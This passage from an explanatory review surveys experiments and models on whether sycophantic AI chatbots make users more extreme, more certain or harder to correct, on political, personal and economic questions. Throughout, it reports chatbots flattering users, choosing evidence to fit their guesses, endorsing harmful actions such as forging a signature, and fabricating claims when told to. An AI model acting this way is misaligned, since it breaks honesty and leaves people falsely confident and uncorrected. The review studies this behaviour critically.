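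A chatbot can also reply to the reasons a person gives, such as discussing her neighbor if she says she supports rent control because the neighbor had to move. Conversations persuade people more than written messages do, which suggests that these replies make a chatbot more persuasive, but knowing about the user in advance adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and explanation, and trained others on details such as age and party. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average. In Lin and colleagues' experiment in Poland, removing personalization made no significant difference, while telling the chatbot not to use facts and evidence reduced the effect from 9.9 to about 2.2 points.

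Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect seems to come from new information. In the British experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Pure praise contains no such information, so it should have little effect in this way. At the same rate, a chatbot that gives the woman five reasons for rent control that are new to her might move her by 1.5 points. That estimate is rough, because the rate comes from chatbots that were trying to change minds, and she probably already knows more of the arguments on her own side.

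These claims can persuade people even when they are accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore influence someone by giving accurate reasons for one side and leaving out the reasons for the other.

A chatbot conversation mostly lacks the opponents behaving badly and the allies mocking them that fill a political feed. The hostile-post experiments on X suggest that such content affects how people feel about the other party, so its absence should make a chatbot's effect on affective polarization smaller. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* by having 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong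 to one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

None of these conversations measurably changed how extreme people's own positions were, but some changed their feelings toward the parties. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing ally, the gap in warmth toward the parties was 5.3 points smaller for those who talked to an agreeing opponent and 3.1 points smaller for those who talked to a disagreeing ally. A month later, these differences were no longer detectable. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether the agreeing ally made anyone more partisan. It does suggest that the effect of agreement on party feelings depends on which party the chatbot claims to belong to, and an ordinary assistant doesn't claim to belong to either.

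Social media feeds show politics to people who came for other things, whereas a chatbot usually discusses politics only when the user brings it up. Many users never do, which makes the average effect smaller. But those who do also choose how to frame the question. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people often search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't recognize that their wording is slanted. A chatbot that answers the question about risks as asked will give a one-sided answer even if it doesn't flatter the user.

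Memory probably makes the effect larger, though feeds also learn from past clicks. In the study described earlier, memory profiles made three of five models more agreeable about personal conflicts. A chatbot with memory could also treat a conclusion from an earlier conversation as settled, when starting fresh might have reopened it. The persuasion experiments can't show how much this matters, because they didn't follow people through months of conversations with the same assistant.

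### What like-minded talk does

Sunstein's theory was about people talking to each other, and a recent experiment tests it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) placed 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text for ten minutes: Medicaid work requirements, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. The researchers tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group, but opinion on two of the policies was so lopsided that 88 groups had no opposing views.

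Li and colleagues scored extremity from 0 to 3, as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale. Talking with like-minded people in the one-sided groups raised it from 2.08 to 2.39 within ten minutes. That is about a third of a standard deviation, roughly equivalent to a third of the people moving one step toward an end of the scale. In the two-sided groups, extremity rose by 0.04, which was not significant, so a single dissenter was enough to prevent most of the increase.

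The researchers did this analysis afterwards and had not randomly assigned people to one-sided groups. More than half of the groups that discussed public broadcasting were one-sided, while all the Medicaid groups had both views, so topic could partly explain the difference between one-sided and mixed groups. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for topic, starting position and demographics. People in one-sided groups also started out slightly more extreme, which left them less room to become more so and makes the result harder to dismiss.

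The results from the two-sided groups are consistent with other research on discussion between people who disagree. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), opinions became less spread out on 91 percent of items after a structured deliberation. In a control group, opinions also became less spread out on nearly all items, but usually by a smaller amount.

A sycophantic chatbot supplies arguments for one side, as Sunstein's like-minded groups do. But Sunstein thought the wish for approval mattered too, and it is unclear how much people want approval from software. Using a chatbot may be closer to writing down your thoughts alone, except that the chatbot replies. Li and colleagues also had some people write down their thoughts alone for seven minutes before the discussion, and these people became 0.14 SD more extreme than people who watched an unrelated video.

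Another group spent those seven minutes with a chatbot told to ask questions and never to praise or criticize the person's position. Before the discussion began, 30 percent of them had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of the people who wrote alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. Talking to a chatbot therefore doesn't always entrench people's views, and much depends on how it responds.

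### Views that fail to move

The feed experiments mostly looked for movement, either in people's opinions or in their feelings toward the parties. Entrenchment can leave both unchanged.

Suppose the woman who favors rent control rates her support at 70. She stays at 70 if she talks to nobody or to a sycophantic chatbot. If she talks to a chatbot that gives both sides, she hears about the effect on housing supply and drops to 60. A study that compares the sycophantic chatbot with no conversation finds no effect, while one that compares it with the balanced chatbot finds an effect of 10 points. Both results are correct, but the 10 points measure the correction she missed, since the sycophantic chatbot didn't change her rating.

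A fuller test would include all three groups and end with the kind of counterargument described earlier. If the counterargument moved people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot less than people who had talked to nobody, the chatbot would have entrenched them. None of the feed results above comes from such a test, so they are weak evidence about entrenchment even where they are strong evidence about movement.

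| How a chatbot differs from a feed | How far opinions move | How firmly people hold them |
|---|---|---|
| It writes content instead of selecting it | Larger effect | Larger, since support is always available |
| It answers the user's own reasons | Larger, mainly when it argues against the user | Larger if it explains away each doubt |
| Opponents and hostile allies are absent | Smaller, especially for feelings toward parties | Larger, since nobody else is there to object |
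| The user raises the topic | Smaller on average, since many never ask | Larger for people who ask slanted questions |
| It can supply much new information | Larger if the reasons are unfamiliar | Larger if the reasons all favor one side |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Probably larger | Probably larger |

The middle column rests partly on randomized experiments, but the right-hand column is mostly inference. On this evidence, the feed finding that carries over best is that a big change in what people see can have a small effect on what they think. The limit of 0.12 SD from the like-minded experiment doesn't carry over, because a ten-minute conversation can exceed it when the chatbot argues for something new. The weak effects of feeds on party hatred probably carry over, since a chatbot leaves out the hostile content that seems to matter most.

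### What "you are right" is worth

An adviser's agreement is evidence that a person is right, but it is weaker evidence if the adviser would often agree even when the person is wrong. A short calculation shows how sycophancy could make people falsely certain and leave their mistakes uncorrected.

Suppose a user is 60 percent sure that rent control has reduced building in her city. An honest adviser would judge the question correctly 80 percent of the time. This adviser gives an honest judgment in half of cases and simply agrees in the other half. If the user is right, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, says that

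odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong).

The listener starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A wary listener, who allows for the adviser's bias, multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and gets 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. A trusting listener, who assumes the adviser is honest, multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and gets 6, a probability of 86 percent.

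If the adviser agrees three times and the trusting listener treats each agreement as independent, she multiplies her odds by 4 three times and reaches 96 to 1, or 99 percent. This ignores the adviser's bias and counts one opinion three times. Three honest friends who had each looked into the question separately would justify 99 percent, but one honest friend who said the same thing three times would justify only 86 percent. A chatbot that answers three times from the same training is often more like the one friend.

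Agreement can then make her hard to correct. Suppose an honest expert, also right 80 percent of the time, now tells her she is wrong, which divides her odds by 4. If she had stayed at 60 percent, she would fall to 27 percent and change her mind, but from 99 percent she falls only to 96. A person can become entrenched in this way even if her position on a survey never changes.

A wary listener avoids false certainty, but she still misses the corrections a sycophantic adviser withholds. With an honest adviser, both the wary and the trusting listener would end up favoring the correct answer 80 percent of the time. With the half-sycophantic adviser, both favor it 70 percent of the time, because the adviser sometimes agrees when it should have corrected them. The wary listener is on average 70 percent sure of her final answer, which matches her accuracy, while the trusting listener is on average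 83 percent sure.

If a second user in the same example is 60 percent sure of the opposite, the two start 20 points apart. After each gets one answer from an honest adviser, the average gap shrinks to 13 points. With the half-sycophantic adviser, it shrinks to about 17 points if both users are wary but grows to 42 if both are trusting. Whether sycophancy narrows or widens a disagreement can therefore depend on what users expect.

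Economists have studied human versions of this problem for decades. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) compares sycophantic AI to a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast, in which workers conform to their boss's opinion because the boss judges their performance. Training on thumbs-up clicks creates a similar incentive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* contains a model in which people choose a number instead of a yes or no. The AI shifts its advice toward each user's leaning by an amount β, and users correct for the amount β̂ they expect. If two users start Δμ apart and give the advice a weight of *w*, then the gap between them changes by

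*w* × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ].

If users correctly anticipate how sycophantic the advice is, it brings them closer together. It drives them apart only if the unexpected sycophancy, added up across both sides, is larger than the original gap. Suppose two people start at 40 and 60, give the advice a weight of one half, and each get advice shifted 8 points toward their own side when they expect a shift of 3. The unexpected 5 points on each side add up to 10, so the gap changes by 0.5 × (10 − 20), from 20 points to 15. If they had expected all 8, it would have fallen to 10. In the accompanying experiment, described earlier, choices converged on average, which could mean that users allowed for some of the bias or that the bias was mild.

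### Examples chosen to fit a guess

The trusting listener took agreement itself as evidence. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot gives the user examples as evidence. The user guesses how something works and tells the chatbot, which then produces examples that would be likely if the guess were true. She assumes the examples come from the world at large and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

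They proved that such users' beliefs don't change on average, across all the guesses people might offer and all the examples they might get. Suppose 60 of 100 people favor one explanation, 30 another and 10 the correct one. After the conversations, the expected numbers are still 60, 30 and 10. But each person has seen examples that fit their own guess, so each becomes surer of it. With unbiased examples, people would have moved toward the correct explanation. A survey of which explanation people favored would find no effect, so research that measures only whether people change their views would miss the increase in confidence.

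To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to guess it and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them new sequences over the remaining rounds, and they could revise their guess each time.

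Of the people given sequences drawn at random from even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent of those given sequences chosen to fit their guess and 5.9 percent of those who used the default GPT-5.1. Confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot chose sequences to fit the guess and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot, but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences.

Most of the difference in confidence therefore came from people who learned that they were wrong. The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. Compared with random sequences, it mainly left mistaken guesses in place. Among people who got sequences chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1 percent found the rule, about half the rate with random sequences. A chatbot that always disagrees also selects its evidence, so it may be a poor remedy for sycophancy.

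Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule, about twice the share with the default chatbot. With only about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that praise made people less likely to find the rule.

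The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about politics. About 16 percent of participants who saw random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming ones, though that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 60 points. The rule was broader than most guesses, so an example that fit the guess always fit the rule too and could never expose the mistake. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a puzzle they had no stake in and, unless they cheated, had nowhere else to look for evidence. Batista and Griffiths note that political beliefs may be harder to shift, or that the effect may be stronger in politics because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense.

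### Spirals in ideal reasoners

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations to explain how some people become certain of outlandish things. In the model, the user starts out 50 percent sure of the true answer to a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of an answer, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60 percent of the time, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, but a sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.

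Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy, and counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. When users assumed the chatbot was impartial, spirals became significantly more common even if only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. When all its replies were sycophantic, half of these users became sure of the false answer, because each user became convinced of whichever answer she happened to favor early on. As in Batista and Griffiths's result, everyone becomes certain while the share of people who believe each answer doesn't change.

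The effect shrank but didn't disappear when the chatbot could report only true evidence. In the simulation, when the user states the false answer, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. An impartial one would report misleading evidence only 40 percent of the time. Once the user's belief in the truth falls below about 29 percent, she states the false answer so often that the selected evidence pushes her further from the truth on average. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones would be enough to take her from 50 percent to below that threshold, so an early run of misleading evidence can reinforce itself even though the chatbot says nothing false.

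Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She was much less vulnerable to spirals, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, they became rarer because the bias was easy to spot. A chatbot limited to true evidence misled her more often than one that made things up, presumably because selective evidence is harder to detect than fabrication.

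The paper's title makes this sound more alarming than it is. If a user understands the chatbot's strategy, probability theory tightly limits how often she can spiral. She starts with even odds, or 1, on the false answer, and while the truth stays the same, those odds average 1 across all possible conversations. To be 99 percent sure of the falsehood, she needs odds of 99. If that happened in more than 1 in 99 conversations, the average would exceed 1. So, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, at most about 1 percent of such users can spiral. Even that could be a lot of people among a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues stress, but it would barely change a national average. The large effects in the simulations all occur among users who assume the chatbot is impartial.

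### Which assumptions matter

Forecasts based on either model therefore depend mainly on whether real users are more like the trusting listener or the wary one. Batista and Griffiths assume a trusting user, while Chandra and colleagues try both. There is some evidence that people discount a source they think is slanted. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. But people may find it harder to suspect a bias in their own favor.

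The amount of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest that 50 to 70 percent of replies from leading models are sycophantic, based on tests with medical and mathematical questions by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths cite a narrower figure from the same tests, the 14.7 percent of cases in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The lower figure seems more relevant to a forecast about misleading agreement, but neither figure comes from political conversations or current models.

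Neither model gives the user any other source of information. If the trusting listener from the earlier example reaches 99 percent after three agreements and then hears three honest people disagree, each with separate knowledge, she returns to 60 percent. Someone who reads the news and argues with relatives will get some of this correction even without seeking it, but someone who takes every question to the same chatbot won't. The same level of sycophancy could therefore matter little for one person and a great deal for another.

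Finally, both models assume that there is a correct answer and that evidence can help people find it. This assumption suits a question like whether rent control reduces building, but it suits questions of value much less well, because there is no sense in which an adviser could be right about those 80 percent of the time. Agreement might still make people surer of their values, but these calculations can't measure how much.

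## Check what each sycophancy experiment compares

In theory, whether a chatbot's agreement makes people more extreme depends on how much they take that agreement at face value. Three sets of experiments tested this with real conversations, and their main results conflict. People who talked about politics with a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain. People who told one about a quarrel became more certain that they had been right. But people who leaned opposite ways on a decision ended up closer together after consulting a chatbot that mostly took each person's side.

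Much of this conflict arises because some researchers compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while others compared it with a neutral one, an ordinary assistant or no conversation. They also measured different outcomes: opinions on partisan issues, people's judgments of their own behavior, and choices in unfamiliar problems.

### Political talk with a validating chatbot

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version instructed to validate their views, one with a version instructed to question those views, and one with the default version.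 A control group discussed owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

According to Iyer, the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

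The validating and questioning chatbots therefore left people about 5 points apart, and nearly half of that gap came from the questioning chatbot. If extremity scores had an SD of 15 to 30 points, which is only a guess, the validating chatbot's effect was about 0.09 to 0.18 SD. That is around the size of the larger feed effects, but the researchers measured it after one conversation and asked about the exact topic people had just discussed.

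The result for GPT-4o without instructions is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it is imprecise. With roughly 270 people per group, the experiment could well have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated the design with GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, summarizes the results on all four topics as showing no effect from standard models.

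The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots offered facts about the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed attitudes. This fits the number puzzle described earlier, in which the choice of examples did more harm than praise did. Because the reported contrast is between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, with no ordinary assistant for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from favorable facts making people more extreme and how much from unfavorable facts making them less so.

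Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The trusting listener in the earlier calculation makes the same mistake, taking a biased adviser for an honest one.

### Eleven models and a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when people describe their own behavior. They first audited 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, counting how often a response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

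The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, which apparently means 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, while the models averaged about 87 percent, or 48 points more. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

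As with news diets, the rates depend on the denominator. For the general questions and the harmful actions, they leave out the majority of responses, which neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 885 of the 3,027 general questions and about 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. Clear endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all responses to the general questions and a tenth of all responses to the harmful actions. When the models did take a side, they were still far more lenient than people.

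### Surer of being right than after criticism

The experiments in the same paper had 2,405 participants. In two of them, about 1,600 people each imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had found the poster at fault but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions, then rated how much they were in the right from 1 to 7. The ratings were 2.04 points higher after the affirming reply in one experiment and 1.53 points higher in the other. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation.

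The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. In it, 800 people discussed a conflict they recalled from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals imply SDs of about 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the effects were roughly 0.6 and 0.25 SD. The first effect is several times larger than most of the feed effects. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading products did at the time, so it was fairly realistic, unlike the validating chatbot in the gun control experiment.

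The comparison chatbot was less ordinary, because it disapproved of what the user had done. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers had told it to be critical but polite for the imagined conflicts. No group went without a reply, so it is unclear which of the two chatbots influenced people.

In the live conversations, people rated themselves about 5.2 on average after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. These averages don't show how much of the difference came from affirmation, because that depends on how people would have rated themselves if they had talked to nobody. If that rating would have been 5.0, affirmation added about 0.2 points and criticism took away 0.8. If it would have been 4.4, affirmation added about 0.8 points and criticism took away 0.2.

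Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They found that people often took neutral responses as implicit approval. If so, a flattering chatbot might affect people in almost the same way as a neutral one, and most of the effect would come from whether anyone criticizes the user.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, found some support for this. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI. In their longer study of personal advice, people felt more certain of their perspective after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than after talking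 to the neutral one. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions. Someone could feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. A chatbot that only spares people criticism can still do harm if they would have apologized after hearing an honest opinion.

Changing the chatbot's tone from warm to mechanical, or telling people that a human rather than an AI wrote the reply, didn't change how strongly affirmation affected their judgments, although they trusted the reply more when they thought a human wrote it. The effect was larger among people who saw the adviser as more objective, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". Labeling advice as AI-generated therefore probably won't protect people much.

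### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an ordinary assistant with having no conversation. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much tax a household owed, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. They took almost all of the decisions from earlier research by other economists, so they could not pick problems that suited a particular result.

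After reading about a decision, people said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then went straight to their final choice. For others, they first talked for about three minutes to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to make it act like an ordinary assistant. For the rest, they talked to a chatbot that had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". The opening message told the chatbot which way the person leaned.

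The ordinary version was measurably sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann had another AI model check the conversations against a list of 201 considerations, such as the higher expected return of the stock fund. On average, 62 percent of the considerations the assistant raised favored the person's leaning. In all 30 decisions, it also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized. Human raters who scored a random sample gave similar ratings.

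### A measure of moving together or apart

To see whether this slant drove people apart, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. Suppose people have $3 and decide how much to send to a stranger. Without a chatbot, those who leaned toward generosity send $1.90 on average and those who leaned the other way send $1.00, a gap of 90 cents. After talking to the chatbot, the first group sends $1.80 and the second sends $1.10, a gap of 70 cents. The gap has shrunk by 20 cents, which is 0.22 SD if the SD of choices without a chatbot is 90 cents.

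The actual results were close to this invented example. Across all 30 decisions, the ordinary assistant moved each group about 0.11 SD toward the other, so they converged by 0.22 SD (95 percent confidence interval about 0.15 to 0.28). Without a chatbot, the groups were about 1.03 SD apart, so a three-minute conversation closed around a fifth of the gap. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one decision, how much to pay for coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence, and one such result in 30 tests could easily be due to chance. The pattern for decisions with a moral side did not differ significantly from the pattern for the others.

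The 0.22 figure probably overstates the convergence somewhat, because three of the decisions offered only two options. A person who already plans to cooperate can't choose to cooperate even more, so a conversation can only produce visible movement away from the original plan. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the estimate fell to 0.134 SD but remained clearly different from zero. This lower estimate is safer to use in a forecast.

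People's confidence followed a different pattern from their choices. After talking to the ordinary assistant, they were more confident that they had made the best decision for them, but the two sides did not become more confident that their initial leanings were right. A survey that measured only how sure people felt would have shown a rise in certainty, which researchers could easily have mistaken for entrenchment.

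### More sycophancy, less convergence

With the extra instruction, the share of considerations on the person's side rose from 62 to 77 percent. The two groups' choices then converged by only 0.03 SD, with a confidence interval from about 0.10 SD of convergence to about 0.04 SD of divergence. So this chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap between the groups compared with no conversation, but it left them about 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary assistant did.

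Two of the published conversations illustrate the difference, though they can't prove it. Both people were deciding how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, and both leaned toward contributing little. The ordinary assistant told one of them that this made sense, suggested 40 to 50 percent as a middle option, and worked out what each dollar would return. That person contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic version told the other person to trust their past experience, and they contributed nothing.

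Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a similar comparison on policy opinions. Each of 200 Americans discussed content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and one was told to judge claims on their merits. The strongly sycophantic version was extreme, as a separate test showed. After simulated users repeatedly pressed it with wrong answers, its accuracy was 8.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 81.9 percent for the one told to judge claims on their merits.

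The four versions still changed people's opinions about equally often. People's views moved away from neutral in 28 percent of conversations with the ordinary version and 26 percent with the strongly sycophantic one, but in only 19 percent with the objective one. Their confidence fell in 14 percent of conversations with the objective version and 4 percent with the ordinary one, though the overall differences in this outcome were not quite significant after correction for multiple testing. The study had about 50 people per version and no group without a conversation, so it could have missed a difference like the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. The results do suggest that an ordinary assistant may already have much of whatever effect sycophancy has on policy opinions, and that making it more independent would change its effect more than making it more flattering.

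### The forecast that 249 experts got wrong

Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what would happen. Of these, 84.7 percent correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic. But when asked to assume it was, 82.3 percent expected it to make choices diverge. Only 10 percent predicted convergence at least as large as the 0.134 SD that Conlon and Schwardmann used for this comparison. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and economists no better than computer scientists.

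Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that placing the survey's question about sycophancy just before the one about divergence probably made the experts think more about flattery and less about the information a chatbot provides. But people worried about sycophantic AI usually start by thinking about flattery too, so the experts' error is still informative. They were right about the content of the conversations but wrong about its effect, much as many people were about one-sided feeds.

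### Why choices converged

People's choices converged after they talked to the ordinary assistant, even though it gave most of its arguments to each user's side. One explanation is that it also supplied useful information. For decisions with a correct answer, talking to it made people's answers 0.12 SD more accurate. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing considerations, or mentioned a number close to the right answer.

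People may also discount flattery they expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, described earlier, only unexpected sycophancy weakens convergence. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they expected the sycophancy.

Other explanations had less support. People who chatted for longer didn't converge more, nor did people whose chatbot asked them more questions, so extra time to think doesn't seem to be the reason. Supportive arguments didn't seem to make people more receptive to opposing ones, and opposing arguments didn't seem to have more influence than supporting ones. But nobody assigned these features of the conversations at random, so all this evidence is correlational. For example, a person who asks better questions may get more facts from the chatbot, but might have reconsidered anyway.

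The idea that people discount flattery also seems to conflict with the other experiments, in which participants described sycophantic chatbots as unbiased or objective. But people might discount an adviser's enthusiasm without calling the adviser biased. They might also find flattery easier to spot when estimating a tax bill than when talking about gun control or a fight with a sister. Nobody has yet measured how much sycophancy people expect in each setting and compared it with how much they get.

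### A survey of 102 other models

Conlon and Schwardmann's result would matter less if their assistant were less sycophantic than most. To check, they sent the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 73.5 percent of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

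They also tested whether their instructions had made the assistant behave unusually. The instructions asked for short answers and told the assistant that it was talking to a research participant. Removing the request for short answers doubled the length of its first replies, but the share of supporting considerations fell only from 64.3 to 62.3 percent. Removing the mention of research made just as little difference.

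The survey covers only a model's first reply to a practical question from a stranger. A model that has talked with its user for months might behave differently, since memory profiles made several models more agreeable in tests by Jain and colleagues. The survey also can't be used to rank models on political or personal questions, because a model that is moderate about stock funds can still be lenient about quarrels. The 11-model audit suggests that many models at the time were very lenient about personal conduct.

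### Whether people want more of it

The experiments also seem to disagree about what people like. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of returning 13 percent higher than people who talked to the critical one did. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones. In Ibrahim and colleagues' project, 500 people tried three unlabeled versions, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or the challenging one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

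Conlon and Schwardmann found the reverse. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a few of them. These differences are tiny, and the underlying model mattered more. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

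These results are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of an ordinary assistant and then levels off. The studies that found a preference for sycophancy compared it with neutrality or criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a product that was already agreeable. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment, and their results fit this pattern. People rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary version, and neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the ordinary one.

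People may also like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations and rate the chatbot, and found that perceived sycophancy had three components. Readers viewed excited chatbots favorably and obsequious ones unfavorably, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it. Instructing a chatbot to flatter more can therefore add the part people dislike. If approval does peak near current levels of sycophancy, companies have more commercial reason to maintain those levels than to increase them.

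Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people which decisions they wanted to discuss with a chatbot. People wanted help more often with complex problems and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They did not prefer to discuss the decisions where the chatbot produced less convergence.

### How far a stock fund resembles an election

The strongest reason to doubt that the convergence result applies to politics is that the decisions were unlike most political ones. People had read about each problem only moments before they said which way they leaned. Their answers weren't tied to a party, family or reputation, and many people earned money for getting them right. Someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has heard the common arguments and may lose friends by changing her mind. The policy about incomes and inflation came closest to politics, but it was hypothetical and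 carried no party label. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may confirm people's views more strongly where identity is at stake.

Settled views are also harder to make more extreme. In the candidate experiments described earlier, Americans' ratings of Trump and Harris moved much less than opinions about a ballot measure on psychedelics did. When political views are firm, new information may therefore cause less convergence, and flattery may cause less divergence. The gun control experiment suggests that identity doesn't prevent divergence entirely, since one validating conversation made people's views somewhat more extreme.

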